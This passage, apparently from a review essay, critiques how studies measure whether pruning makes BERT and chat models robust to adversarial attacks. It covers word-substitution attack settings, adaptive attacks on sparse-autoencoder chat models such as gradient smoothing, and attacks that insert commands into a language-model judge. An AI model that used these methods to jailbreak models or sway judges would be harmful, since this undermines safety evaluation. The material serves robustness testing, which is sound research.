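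Training length is a more plausible explanation, because Xi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for ten epochs instead of three. The same increase considerably helped the partly randomized BERT in the earlier study. But the effect seems to depend on the data, since ordinary BERT scored about the same on IMDB in both papers (12.2% and 11.8%).

Attack settings matter more in other comparisons. *RoSearch* set TextFooler's similarity threshold to 0.7, whereas the defence benchmark *Searching for an Effective Defender* used 0.84. If both numbers refer to the same scale, the lower threshold lets the attacker use looser synonyms and should reduce accuracy under attack. Yet dense BERT scored higher in *RoSearch* than in the study by Zheng and colleagues, so some other difference must have outweighed the threshold.

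The BERT-Attack results are a clearer sign that the papers used different settings. On SST-2, EarlyRobust scored 22.7% against this attack in its own paper and 30.2% in *Towards Robust Pruning*, where it was much sparser. Its score against TextFooler fell from 28.8% to 15.6% between the same two papers. Both attacks work by substituting words, so heavier pruning is unlikely to raise one score that much while lowering the other so sharply. *Towards Robust Pruning* probably used a weaker version of BERT-Attack. In the EarlyRobust paper, Xi and colleagues required a sentence similarity of only 0.2 for BERT-Attack, which leaves the attacker a lot of freedom.

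Limits on queries probably matter less than limits on changed words. The benchmark's query limit for an average AG News item is about seven times the number of queries TextFooler needed against plain BERT. Li and colleagues note that most attacks have no limit on changed words and sometimes replace every word in a sentence. Their own limit on IMDB is 10% of the words, or about 20 words in an average review.

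### Choosing the sparsity that looks best

Zheng and colleagues reported only the most robust ticket. This favours the method, because the best of several noisy measurements tends to have been raised by chance.

Suppose nine tickets all have a true accuracy under attack of 25%, and their measurement errors are independent with a standard error of 1.5 points, about what a test on 872 sentences gives. The highest of the nine measured accuracies will average about 27.2%. The real bias from picking the highest is probably smaller, because all the tickets are tested on the same sentences and so share much of the sampling error. This bias could account for a gain of a point or two.

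Researchers may also test a competing method at a sparsity that doesn't suit it. Li and colleagues tested EarlyRobust at 50% to match their own model, although its designers recommend removing less. At that sparsity, it scored 2.9 points higher than ordinary BERT, compared with 10.9 points higher at the moderate sparsity that Xi and colleagues chose. Both results may be accurate. The smaller gain is what a developer who has to remove half the model needs to know, but it is weak evidence of how well EarlyRobust works within its recommended range.

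### Whether the changed sentence still means the same

An attack on a classifier is fair only if the correct label stays the same. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler broke this rule. A review said that the filmmakers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". The attack changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's answer changed from positive to negative. Most readers would also call the new version negative, but the test counts BERT's answer as an error.

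Morris and colleagues asked people whether altered sentences preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Sentences altered by the TextFooler attack averaged 3.28, below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4. In half of the sentences, a grammar checker also found more errors after the change than before. When the researchers raised the attack's similarity thresholds and added the grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

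The same work shows that an earlier comparison between attacks was misleading. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than an older attack that uses a genetic algorithm, but it also accepted looser synonyms, with a minimum word similarity of 0.5 instead of 0.75. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same constraints, the genetic algorithm's search succeeded more often.

An altered sentence can pass a strict similarity threshold and still differ in meaning from the original. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) points out that TextFooler changes one word at a time and compares each version with the previous one, so the finished sentence can be much less similar to the original than the threshold requires at each step. For example, if each change turns a sentence's vector by 20 degrees, the similarity between one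 version and the next is 0.94, but after three changes in the same direction, the similarity to the original is only 0.5. Correcting this check and training BERT on extra altered data cut the attack's success rate from 84.99% to 16.11% in one case and from 90.47% to 13.74% in another. Part of that drop comes from the extra training, which is a defence rather than a correction to the test.

*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022), which also relies on a large survey of human judgements, calls the attack success rate fundamentally flawed because it hides the quality of the sentences. Fixed constraints alone don't solve this problem. The benchmark by Li and colleagues makes defences comparable, but it uses TextFooler's usual similarity threshold of 0.84, so some of its altered sentences probably differ in meaning from the originals too.

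This affects pruning in particular. A sparse model that responds less to every adjective would keep its answer when "riveting" becomes "baffling", and would be scored as robust for doing so. Its clean accuracy might fall only slightly. To check for this, researchers could have people relabel the altered sentences and then score the dense and sparse models against the new labels. If the sparse model's advantage shrank, part of that advantage came from responding less to words that change the correct label.

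### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who knows how a model was pruned can adapt to it, and publishing the weights also reveals the pruning mask. A test against an attacker who doesn't adapt may therefore measure only how unfamiliar the attacker is with the defence. For example, the small distilled models that Guo and colleagues tested withstood more than half of the sentences that had fooled the full BERT, but few of the attacks aimed directly at them.

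The reverse assumption, that the defender knows the attacker's methods, is less realistic. Li and colleagues don't let any defence in their benchmark use the attacker's list of synonyms. They point out that nearly all the defences with a mathematical guarantee had relied on such a list.

Most of the pruning studies run TextFooler directly against the sparse model, but pruning may distort the confidence scores that guide the attack. An adaptive attacker could instead rank the words with a dense BERT fine-tuned on the same task, then try the replacements on the sparse model. Suppose the sparse model classifies 43 of 100 sentences correctly under the direct attack and 60 under the attack that uses the dense model's ranking, but only 30 sentences are classified correctly under both. The accuracy under attack is then 30%, because a real attacker can try both methods.

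In a chat model with a sparse autoencoder, inactive features pass back no gradient. Testers attacking such a model can replace the abrupt cut-off at zero with a smooth slope when they compute gradients, leaving the model's answers unchanged, or they can use a search that needs no gradients. If an elaborate attack does worse than a plain request, as GCG did on both Llama models with autoencoders, the search has failed and its success rate does not measure the defence. Testers should also increase the number of search steps until the success rate levels off.

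### Who judges a chat model's answers

The measured attack success rate on a chat model also depends on who or what judges whether an answer is harmful. In the autoencoder study, three ways of judging the same answers from dense models gave success rates between 23.2% and 96.0%, a wider range than most reported effects of sparsity.

If a judge correctly flags a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, a true harmful-answer rate of $h$ produces a measured rate of

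$$\hat h = s\,h + f\,(1-h).$$

With $s=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, a dense model with a true rate of 50% has a measured rate of 50%, and a pruned model with a true rate of 20% has a measured rate of 26%. The judge's errors shrink the gap but keep its direction. This holds only if $s$ and $f$ are the same for both models, and pruning can change them by making answers vaguer or less coherent.

Incoherent answers can change the result even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a dense model refuses 40 of 100 harmful requests and gives harmful answers to the other 60. After pruning, it still refuses 40, but gives 30 harmful answers and 30 that make no sense.

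| How the test treats incoherent answers | Dense success rate | Pruned success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As successful attacks, because they contain no refusal | 60% | 60% |
| As failed attacks | 60% | 30% |
| Left out | 60% | 43% |

The pruned model does not refuse more often, so reporting only the middle row would make the damage look like an improvement in safety. Researchers can avoid this by reporting refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and incoherent answers separately. They should also test the model on harmless requests of similar length and difficulty. If about 30% of its answers to those requests are also incoherent, the pruning has damaged the model in general.

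An attacker can also influence a language model used as a judge. Maloyan distinguishes attacks that insert a command to the judge from attacks that change the content it evaluates. An automated search for such attacks succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against a small Gemma judge. The success rate fell to 19.3% with a committee of seven different models that decided by majority vote. If a jailbreak test shows the judge the attacker's whole prompt, text meant to influence the chat model might also influence the judge.

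Voting helps most when the judges make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if all five mistake fluent nonsense for a harmful answer, the vote does not correct the error. Human labels on a sample of answers from both the dense and the pruned model would reveal this shared error.

### A test protocol

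A fair test of whether sparsity improves robustness would combine these steps:

1. **Match the baselines.** Train the dense model for as long as the sparse one, and also train a dense model with a strong defence such as FreeLB++. If pruning starts from an already robust model, as layer copying did with its averaged BERT, compare the result with that model.
2. **Report the whole curve.** Measure clean accuracy and accuracy under attack from 0% sparsity to the point where the model fails, and state how much of the whole model each level removes, including embeddings. Choose the best sparsity for every method on separate validation sentences, then test it once on new ones.
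3. **Repeat the search and the training with several seeds.** Attack every model on the same sentences and count those on which only one of two models survives. The difference between EarlyRobust and FreeLB on SST-2 in the paper by Xi and colleagues, for instance, is about five sentences. At 150 queries per sentence, attacking nine sparsities with five seeds each takes about 6 million runs of BERT on short texts, which is affordable. Billion-weight models would need fewer sparsities or a smaller sample.
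4. **Adapt the attack to the defence.** Use at least one attack that played no part in the pruning or search, give the attacker full knowledge of the mask or autoencoder, and count an input as broken if any attack succeeds. Have people check a sample of the altered sentences or harmful answers.
5. **Measure clean accuracy on more than one task.** In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, random pruning cost at most a point on IMDB and AG News, but 8.8 points on SST-2. For a chat model, the tests should cover knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and how often it refuses harmless requests.
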